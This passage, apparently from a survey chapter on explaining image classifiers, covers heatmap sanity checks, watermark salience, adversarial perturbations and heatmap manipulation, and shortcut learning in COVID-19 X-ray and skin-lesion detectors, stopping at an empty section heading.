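Suppose the output for the reference picture is 0.1. One heatmap's ordering gives outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 after each of four steps, and another's gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The average increases over the reference output are 0.7 and 0.375, so the first heatmap did better at identifying the pixels that raise the output.

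The weakness of deleting pixels is that they must be replaced with something. A photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop sharply because the picture is strange rather than because the deleted pixels mattered. Li and colleagues warn that removing even pixels with low scores can cause an enormous change in the output.

Blurring is a gentler way to remove information from a picture. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of each picture with blurred copies, which keep the colours but remove the texture. They acknowledge that even this produces partly implausible pictures, and that different replacements give different results. In the aeroplane pictures, for example, a researcher who "deleted" the blue bands by filling them with noise would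 measure a much larger effect than one who filled them with another shade of blue, because noise itself counts as evidence against an aeroplane for this network.

### Heatmaps that survived random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the picture the same and randomized the model's weights, whereas a deletion test changes the picture and keeps the model. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that reflects what the original network learned should change when the weights are randomized.

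They began with a network trained on ImageNet and a photograph of a small bird. They replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the heatmap again. Then they randomised the next block of layers, and the next, until after 17 steps nothing the network had learned was left. At each step they ranked the pixels by score and measured how well the ranking agreed with the original.

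The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation did not change, even when the whole network was random. This method traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative signals on the way. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Someone who saw the outline of the bird might well take it as evidence that the network had recognised the bird. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, and Grad-CAM, which marks broader regions, both passed the test.

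Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Both multiply by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the heatmap whatever the weights are. The bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the rankings still agreed with the originals, but when they kept the signs, the agreement fell to zero almost at once. The heatmaps had changed from evidence for the bird to an arbitrary mixture of evidence for and against, but this was hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP directly, but the result matters for it because LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input in common networks without constant terms.

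Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, object to using the test to rank methods. A method that produced pure noise would get the best possible result, because two random patterns have nothing in common. They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make the lake affect the output, so the lake should be blank in both heatmaps. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer in such a network left many of its output scores close to their original values.

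These are good reasons not to treat the largest change as the best result, and Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all. However, their argument about the lower layers cannot justify a heatmap that stays the same when every layer has random weights.

The test's result also depends on the choice of pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test: its heatmap for the trained network concentrated on the object that determined the label, while its heatmaps for the comparison models marked both regions. In a picture of a single bird on a plain background, even a good heatmap may have little to mark besides the bird.

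### Watermarks that carried no information

A developer looking for shortcuts needs to distinguish a model that relies on an artefact from a similar model that does not, which is harder than distinguishing a trained network from a random one. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) set up this comparison in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

The researchers made three versions of the training data. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks. They trained the same kind of neural network on each version and tested each network on pictures of all three kinds.

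| Training pictures | AUC, watermark mostly on dogs | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermark | Relative importance of the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.6–1.8 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.9–3.2 |

The models in the first row used the watermark as a shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer indicated a dog. Watermark placement barely affected the models in the second row.

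The last column shows how strongly the heatmaps marked the watermark when it was present. It divides the average pixel score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 1 means the area got no special emphasis. The figures are averaged over dogs and cats, and use the version of LRP that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their network. The heatmaps marked the watermark only slightly more strongly for models that relied on it than for models to which it was uninformative, and they marked it most strongly for models trained without watermarks.

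Clark and colleagues found much the same with all five attribution methods they tried. They used R² to measure how much of the variation in relative importance each factor accounted for. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for at most 3%. They conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture.

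Reversing the colour code supports them. They stored dark pixels as high numbers and light ones as low numbers, which leaves the pictures and the models' accuracy essentially unchanged. Two of the methods, including LRP-ε, now emphasised the watermarked area less than the same area without a watermark. Rules that multiply by the pixel's value would be expected to do this, because the pale watermark now consisted of numbers near zero. The version of LRP in the table still emphasised the watermark, so the two versions gave conflicting results for the same models and pictures.

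### How far the watermark result goes

The study tests whether heatmaps highlight features that carry information about the answer, not whether they are faithful. The models trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures but only 0.85 to 0.87 when some pictures had watermarks. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, so a heatmap that highlights it may be accurate. Clark and colleagues point out that a model trained with uninformative watermarks might also use the watermark's pixels to work out what the animal underneath looks like. These possibilities make the heatmaps look more faithful, but they don't help a developer tell whether a highlighted watermark means the model has learned a shortcut.

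A more serious limitation is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores before averaging them, which removed their signs. A model that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs should give it positive relevance for "dog", while a model without that link might give it a mixture of positive and negative relevance. Without the signs, the two can look alike. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the difference between trained and random networks could lie almost entirely in the signs, and Binder and colleagues insist on keeping them for that reason. Signed heatmaps might have separated the models better, but Clark and colleagues did not report that comparison.

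The 3% figure also understates the difference between the models, because Clark and colleagues calculated it from pictures with and without watermarks together. All the models gave the area about the same emphasis in pictures without a watermark, and the large gap between the two kinds of picture adds variation that training could not explain. A rough calculation from their published averages and standard errors suggests that training accounted for about 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. That difference is real, but still too small to rely on when looking at a single heatmap.

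Clark and colleagues tested small neural networks with a watermark covering about 12% of the picture, using each method's standard settings. They did not test the Fisher vector classifier, and a smaller mark might give different results.

### The horse tag in the light of the watermark study

Removing the tag from a horse image changed the Fisher vector classifier's output, and so did adding it to a car image. These results do not depend on any heatmap, and the watermark study does not cast doubt on them. The study does cast doubt on the idea that the heatmap's bright corner was enough to reveal the shortcut, because a conspicuous tag might also have been bright in the heatmap of a classifier that had learned nothing from it.

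Even so, salience does not easily explain everything in the 2019 heatmaps. For the same tagged photograph, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider. SpRAy found separate groups for the tag in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, but not in the network's heatmaps or in the photographs. If the heatmaps had reflected only what stood out in the pictures, the tag should have produced groups in all three. Part of the difference may come from using different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which Lapuschkin and colleagues did not vary separately. Edges also do not easily explain the blue bands, which had almost none, though the bands' brightness could have played a part.

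The heatmaps therefore helped the researchers choose what to edit, leading them to one corner and a strip of blue out of thousands of photographs. The claim that the network did not use the hurdles is less certain, because it depends on heatmaps that no one has checked by editing the images. Painting out the hurdles and running the network again would test it directly.

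## Images altered too little for a person to notice

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is chosen to alter a model's output and is too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a famous example in which researchers added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda. A network then classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

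People can't see these perturbations, unlike the copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. They raise three separate questions: whether a tiny change flips the decision, whether it changes the explanation while the decision stays the same, and whether an explanation can show that a decision depends on patterns this fragile. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### A decision that flips while the heatmap stays the same

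Suppose that a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A picture of a dog has a score of −1. Someone now changes every pixel by 0.02, making it brighter if its weight is positive and darker if its weight is negative. That is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each pixel's contribution rises by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the total effect is:

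change in score = 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2

The score is now +1 and the answer is "cat". A heatmap of the contributions looks the same as before, because a change of 0.0002 is 4% of the 0.005 that a mid-grey pixel contributes in either direction.

The perturbation works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.02 (0.0002 times the square root of 10,000). A classifier can therefore be accurate on images with random noise and still misclassify images with noise chosen to shift its score.

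### What gradients and integrated gradients measure

The simplest heatmap for a neural network shows the gradient of the score S with respect to each pixel xᵢ:

gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A pixel's gradient measures how fast the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. In the linear classifier, the gradient is the pixel's weight, so the heatmap is the same for every picture, including the dog before and after the perturbation.

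Because a gradient only describes tiny changes, it can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose that a pixel raises the score by 2 points per unit of brightness until it reaches 0.5, and has no further effect above that. If the pixel is white, its gradient is 0, even though turning it black would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients deal with this by comparing the picture with a baseline b, such as a completely black picture:

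integrated gradientᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual picture, and the integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. In the example, the gradient is 2 along half of that line and 0 along the rest, so the average is 1 and the white pixel gets 1 point.

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the baseline, a property Sarpong and Commey call completeness. Each score therefore measures how much a pixel contributed to that difference, and it depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, which can also happen with LRP. Researchers also use the average picture or a blurred copy as the baseline.

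### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Many researchers used to think that adversarial perturbations exploited flaws in a model, such as noise it had memorised from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that perturbations can also exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the right answer, and robust if it stays correlated after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed. With y = +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature f is:

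- useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- robust if the average is still above zero when an adversary makes y × f(x) as low as possible for each picture

The linear classifier's score, f(x), is a useful feature if it averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, because y × f(x) then averages 1, where y is the label (+1 for cats, −1 for dogs). But the feature is not robust, because changing each pixel by 0.02 can lower that average to −1.

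To test whether such fragile patterns are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that this network would classify it as a randomly chosen category, and gave it that category's label. To a person, the altered pictures look ordinary but wrongly labelled, such as a dog labelled "plane". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone. It classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from patterns that a person can't see in the training pictures.

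In a stricter version, they replaced every label with the next one on the list, so that all the dogs received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the dogs' visible features would then misclassify dogs in the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. On ImageNet pictures of nine groups of animals, networks scored 87.9% after training with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the animals.

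Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They first trained a robust network on the perturbed version of each picture that misled it most, so that it learned not to rely on fragile patterns. They then rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures to keep mainly the features this network used, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. For comparison, they did the same with the features of a standard network.

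| How the network was trained | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, perturbations up to 0.25 | Accuracy, perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robust training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

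The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each colour value by less than 0.01. Filtering the pictures protected the network in the third row considerably without changing the training procedure, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

### Real evidence or artefacts?

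In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. A simple model that used only robust features and was trained on the randomly labelled pictures scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so such traces could account for part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the result for the ImageNet animals.) With shifted labels, the same model scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result is the better evidence for invisible patterns.

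*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain no useful pattern. Perturbations made for one network often fool others, and in one test 82.5% of standard perturbations did so. But Nakkiran produced perturbations that fooled the original network 99.3% of the time and a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time. When Nakkiran used these perturbations to repeat the experiment with shifted labels, the trained network got 2.8% of the test pictures right, compared with 33.2% for standard perturbations.

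Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed that all perturbations exploit useful patterns. They argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because some of the vulnerability comes from patterns that help networks classify normal pictures. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes perturbations that exploit useful patterns from those that don't.

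Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Small activations of many unrelated features can then add up to a large change in another feature that shares their neurons, much as small pixel changes added up in the linear classifier. On this account, the mislabelled pictures were informative because the perturbations contained mixtures of signals from useful features. In small artificial networks, more sharing made the network more vulnerable, and robust training reduced the sharing. The account is less certain for real networks, because in ResNet18, a widely used image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robust training and had to measure sharing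 indirectly.

A pattern can predict the label in test pictures and still be an artefact, like the copyright tag. Buckner compares such patterns to lens flare, which indicates where the light source is but is partly a product of the camera. But a pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds can see colours in each other's plumage that humans cannot, and those colours may matter in courtship.

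Buckner suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern in the world has predictable effects. The evidence from the first check is mixed. Perturbations that fool one network often fool others, which suggests that the patterns are not peculiar to one network. But *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Li and others, which argues that the patterns are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that fragile patterns mislead the standard networks on these pictures.

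*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images and found that useful fragile patterns were common. Such a pattern might come from the disease or from the scanner.

### Heatmaps that change while the prediction stays the same

In the linear classifier, the decision changed but the heatmap did not. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that small perturbations can also change the heatmap without changing the label. They searched for such perturbations in 512 ImageNet pictures that a network had classified correctly, and tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. In one picture of a truck, the area highlighted by the heatmaps moved from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the picture a truck.

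When the researchers randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness steps, fewer than 30% of the heatmaps' 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, though the heatmaps' overall shape did not change substantially. Deliberately chosen perturbations changed the heatmaps far more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated.

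In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and made heatmaps match a target of their choice. They altered a picture of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat picture, and produced another heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The technique worked for all six methods they tried, including LRP and integrated gradients, with 100 pictures per method. The classifications never changed, and the network's probabilities barely changed. They got comparable results on three other networks. One of the six methods was Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps had stayed largely the same when all of a network's weights were randomised, so a method can be insensitive to the model and still be vulnerable to changes in the picture.

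The same weakness appears in audio models and in newer types of network. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026), inaudible changes to recordings distorted the heatmaps of detectors for AI-generated audio without changing the detectors' labels. The heatmaps were more fragile for a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, than for the older convolutional type. The comparison covered only audio classifiers, so it does not establish how fragile explanations of language models are.

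### Why a small step can transform a heatmap

The score is like height in a hilly landscape. Contour lines join points of equal height, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Walking along a straight contour leaves the uphill direction unchanged, but a short step around a hairpin bend can change that direction sharply while the height stays the same.

A picture with thousands of pixels is a point in a landscape with thousands of dimensions, and a neural network's contours bend in many places. Most image networks replace negative sums with zero, which puts sharp corners in the contours. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gradient's direction can change in a version of the network with rounded corners:

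change in direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the contour

Similar pictures can be separated by a short straight-line distance but be far apart along a curved contour, which allows an even larger change. The linear classifier has straight contours and a curvature of zero, so its gradient never changes.

This also explains why the two kinds of fragility can occur separately. A perturbation has to cross contours to flip a decision, but it can transform a heatmap by moving along one. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most damages the prediction with the one that most damages the heatmap in 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and concluded that the two can be at right angles. A network that resists attacks on its decisions may therefore still have heatmaps that are easy to manipulate.

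### Smoothing the heatmap or retraining the network

One remedy is to average out the bends. SmoothGrad adds random noise to N copies of the picture, computes the gradient for each copy and takes the average:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) × Σₙ gradientᵢ(x + noiseₙ)

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a faster method, which smooths the sharp corners in the network's function while computing the heatmap. It needs one calculation instead of the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically uses. Both methods could recover the original heatmap from a manipulated picture. Their heatmaps were also much harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly.

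However, neither method changes the network that makes the decision. The rounded version is a slightly different network, and SmoothGrad describes average behaviour around a picture. If the noise destroys a fine pattern that the decision depends on, smoothing can remove that pattern from the explanation even though the decision still depends on it just as much. Ilyas and colleagues make this objection to methods that tidy up explanations, including SmoothGrad, arguing that they hide features that are predictive for the model.

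Robust training, which teaches a network to resist such small alterations, tends to make its gradients look more like the object in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple mathematical case, in which a classifier separates two overlapping clouds of points. A standard classifier's gradient can point well away from the line between the clouds' centres, because the classifier relies on directions in which small differences help tell the clouds apart. Robust training makes the classifier less sensitive to those directions, which can bring the gradient closer to that line.

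A clearer heatmap of a robust network can therefore be faithful, since the network relies less on patterns people cannot see. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4.4 percentage points. It reduces the fragility but does not remove it, as the network still got 29.1% of pictures wrong under the larger perturbations.

### Whether a good explanation has to be stable

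Changing a picture slightly and checking whether the explanation stays the same tests an explanation method's stability, but stability alone cannot show that an explanation is faithful. A method that produced the same heatmap for every picture would also pass.

An explanation method can be correct even if its explanation changes when a picture is altered too little for a person to notice. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient heatmap correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. If the two heatmaps differ, the network's sensitivity has changed. A method that gave the same explanation for both pictures would misrepresent a network whose sensitivity had changed.

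This is a good defence of gradients as a measure of sensitivity to tiny changes, but people usually read a heatmap as showing the evidence for a decision. When Dombrowski and colleagues made a heatmap spell out a sentence, the network gave almost the same probabilities as before, and there is no reason to think it had started using the letters' shapes as evidence. A doctor who used such a heatmap to choose a biopsy site could be badly misled, even though the gradient was correct.

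A fairer test would compare changes in the heatmap with changes in the network's behaviour. For example, a researcher could blur the dog's head in the original picture and in the altered one. If the score drops equally in both, but only one heatmap marks the head, the heatmaps are a poor guide to which parts of the picture the decision depends on.

### Whether an explanation can reveal a fragile pattern

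Heatmaps are badly suited to revealing patterns that people can't see, because they show where in an image a network is sensitive but not what it is sensitive to. A bright patch on a dog's fur could mean that the network uses the visible texture, an invisible pattern in the same pixels, or both. In the linear classifier, a heatmap of the gradient would look like random speckle and would not show that the decision is easy to flip.

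To find how far a perturbation can move the score, we can add up the sizes of the same gradients and multiply by the largest allowed change, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The dog's score was only 1 point below zero, so a perturbation could change the decision. For a neural network, this calculation is only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the picture does.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on fragile patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is too strong if an explanation may state only that a decision depends on something people cannot see, but it is more convincing for explanations that are supposed to show what the pattern is. An adversarial perturbation is a counterfactual explanation. It proves that the decision is fragile, but a person comparing the original and altered pictures still can't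 see why the model labels one a panda and the other a gibbon.

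## COVID-19 detectors that relied on where an X-ray came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so many groups took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that networks trained this way relied heavily on signs of where an X-ray came from.

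In an announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this situation "worst-case confounding". If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis, even the lettering on the X-rays. As with the tagged horse pictures, accuracy on held-out images from the same sources can't reveal such a shortcut.

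### Rebuilding the detectors

The published papers usually gave instructions for building a model but did not include the trained model, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the team trained its own versions. The fullest account, DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), covers ten designs, three of which other groups had created specifically for COVID-19.

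The researchers trained the models on two datasets. The mixed-source dataset imitated the published studies by combining 112,120 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 408 images from an online collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. Even in the Valencia dataset, which looked safer because all its images came from one region of Spain, the 96,270 negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals at a different time.

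After training on the mixed-source data, the main network had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but only 0.76 on the Valencia images. After training on the Valencia data, it scored 0.995 on held-out Valencia images and 0.70 on the mixed-source ones. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second. The other nine designs also did much worse on outside data.

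DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differing labels, rather than a flaw in the network, could explain the drop in AUC on outside data. X-rays in scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas many patients in the Valencia data had a positive laboratory test but might have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers retrained the network, counting Valencia X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. The AUC on outside data rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, so the difference in labels accounts for little of the drop.

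### What the heatmaps marked outside the lungs

To find out what the networks were using, the team computed heatmaps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The baselines were negative X-rays from the training data, so the scores describe how a network's output for an image differs from its output for a typical negative image.

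Some heatmaps marked the lungs. Many also marked the letters that label the left and right sides of the body, which differed in style between the sources. Others marked arrows from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. For one positive X-ray, the heatmap was brightest in the bottom corners, and for another it marked only the diaphragm. Apart from the lungs, radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

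The researchers checked the heatmaps with a kind of deletion test on 100 X-rays. They replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with pixels from an average positive image, which changed the output more than replacing random pixels did. Doing better than random pixels is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which of the marked structures mattered. The heatmaps may also have marked the white letters only because they stood out, as with the watermarks on the cat and dog pictures.

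Other teams had used heatmaps without finding anything wrong. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the best-known detectors, published explanations for three X-rays, and several other groups published them for one to three. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that these models relied on shortcuts too and recommend examining a large sample of images.

### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

The team also trained generative networks to alter X-rays. One network, the generator, changes a negative X-ray, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the result from real positive X-rays. The generator improves until the two are hard to tell apart. A second generator converts positive X-rays into negative ones. Training penalises the pair if converting an image and then converting it back fails to restore the original, which discourages needless changes:

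F(G(x)) ≈ x

Here x is a negative X-ray, G makes it look positive and F reverses the change.

When the generators added signs of COVID-19, they made both lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease. They also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes show how the two sources differ, and so what a detector could use, but not what a particular detector does use, because the generators were trained against their own discriminators rather than the detectors.

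The researchers gave the altered images to the detectors, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. To change the classification, the alterations must have included features the detectors responded to. However, the lungs, markers and borders could all change in the same image, so the reversal doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Swapping the markers and moving the shoulders

To isolate the effect of the side markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score, in log odds, rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still means a probability of nearly 99%. The marker had a large influence, but it did not determine the prediction by itself.

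Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more.

Patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the COVID-positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. They repeated the marker test on 20 X-rays and the shoulder test on another 20, and both edits again had significantly larger effects than random patches.

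The evidence for the individual cues therefore varies in strength:

| Possible cue | Heatmaps | Generated images | Direct edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side markers | Marked | Changed | Changed the score |
| Shoulder position | Marked | No separate result | Changed the score |
| Image borders | Marked | Changed | Not tested |
| Diaphragm and heart outline | Marked | No separate result | Not tested |
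| Cloudiness of the lungs | Sometimes marked | Changed | Not tested |

Heatmaps are the only evidence for the claim that the detectors used the diaphragm and the heart outline, but the claim about side markers has enough support without them.

### Whether testing at another hospital is enough

The drop in AUC exposed the problem before anyone had computed a heatmap, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both datasets, for example, men made up a larger share of the positive source than of the negative one. When the researchers retrained the network to predict a patient's sex, its AUC was above 0.94 even on outside data. A detector could therefore gain accuracy on both datasets by recognising men.

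This shows only that the network could use sex as a shortcut. The researchers also conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since half of it disappeared on outside data and shortcuts could explain some of the rest. But a shortcut can also cause errors on outside data, which hides some of a model's ability to recognize real signs of disease. In the mixed-source data, X-rays taken from front to back were less common in the positive source than in the negative one (26% against 40%), while in Valencia they were far more common in the positive source (58% against 5%). A detector that had learned the mixed-source pattern would do worse in Valencia than one that ignored it, so the drop in AUC can't measure how much of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

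A detector of collapsed lungs provides better evidence that shortcuts can work at other hospitals. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of a network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on those that did not. Doctors insert these drains after finding a collapsed lung. Relying on the drain would therefore work at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it would fail for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

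However, researchers can find this fault without a heatmap by comparing the model's results on X-rays with and without drains. Similarly, testing a COVID-19 detector separately on men and women would stop it from gaining accuracy by recognising sex. DeGrave and colleagues are right that a good average score at another hospital is not enough, but more detailed testing can reveal much of what that score misses. Explanations are most useful when researchers don't know which groups to compare.

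### What better data achieved

Identifying a shortcut did not make it easy to fix. The researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which removed the text markers, and retrained the network, but it did no better on outside data. They suspect that it switched to other differences between the sources. *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022) reports that blacking out everything except the lungs didn't help either, and traces the bias to differences in overall pixel values, not to text or symbols. These differences also appear inside the lungs, so a heatmap that marked only the lungs could look reassuring even if the model was still recognising the source.

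Collecting more suitable images worked better. The researchers replaced the negative X-rays in the Valencia data with ones from the same hospitals and period as the positive ones. The new dataset was about a twentieth of the size, yet the AUC on the mixed-source images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, and inside and outside performance differed little. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while better data had "a very sizable impact". The new network's heatmaps concentrated more on the lungs but still marked some areas outside them. It is less certain whether the network still relied on shortcuts, because that finding depends on heatmaps.

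DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their results support outside testing and matched data more strongly, since outside testing revealed the problem and matched data reduced it, while the explanations mainly helped to identify its causes.

### Skin-lesion classifiers with sensible and accidental criteria

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), members of the same group then used generated images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking harmless lesions. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps. The researchers trained each generator together with the classifier it was meant to explain, which they had not done for the X-rays. For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the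 classifier rated benign and another that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, recorded the differences in thousands of images.

The generated images differed most often in the darkness of the lesion. Four of the classifiers consistently treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. Some also responded to irregular pigment networks, another recognised warning sign. But the images also differed in the colour balance of the photograph and in the hair and texture of the surrounding skin. Some of these criteria may be reasonable. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, for instance, may indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, though they are not part of established diagnostic guidelines.

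The researchers confirmed the effect of colour by shifting the tint of 20,260 photographs. A pinker tint made one classifier's outputs more benign and another's more malignant. The researchers could not test most of the other criteria this way, because no available tool could reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The evidence that the classifiers used sensible criteria therefore depends more on the generated images than the evidence about tint does.

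In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference, and it appeared mainly in the malignant versions. The classifiers could be rating lesions on dark skin as more dangerous, or they could be responding to poor lighting, and the generated images could not show which. A heatmap would have been even less informative, because a change in tint or lighting affects the whole picture.

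### Recent audits and what regulators ask for

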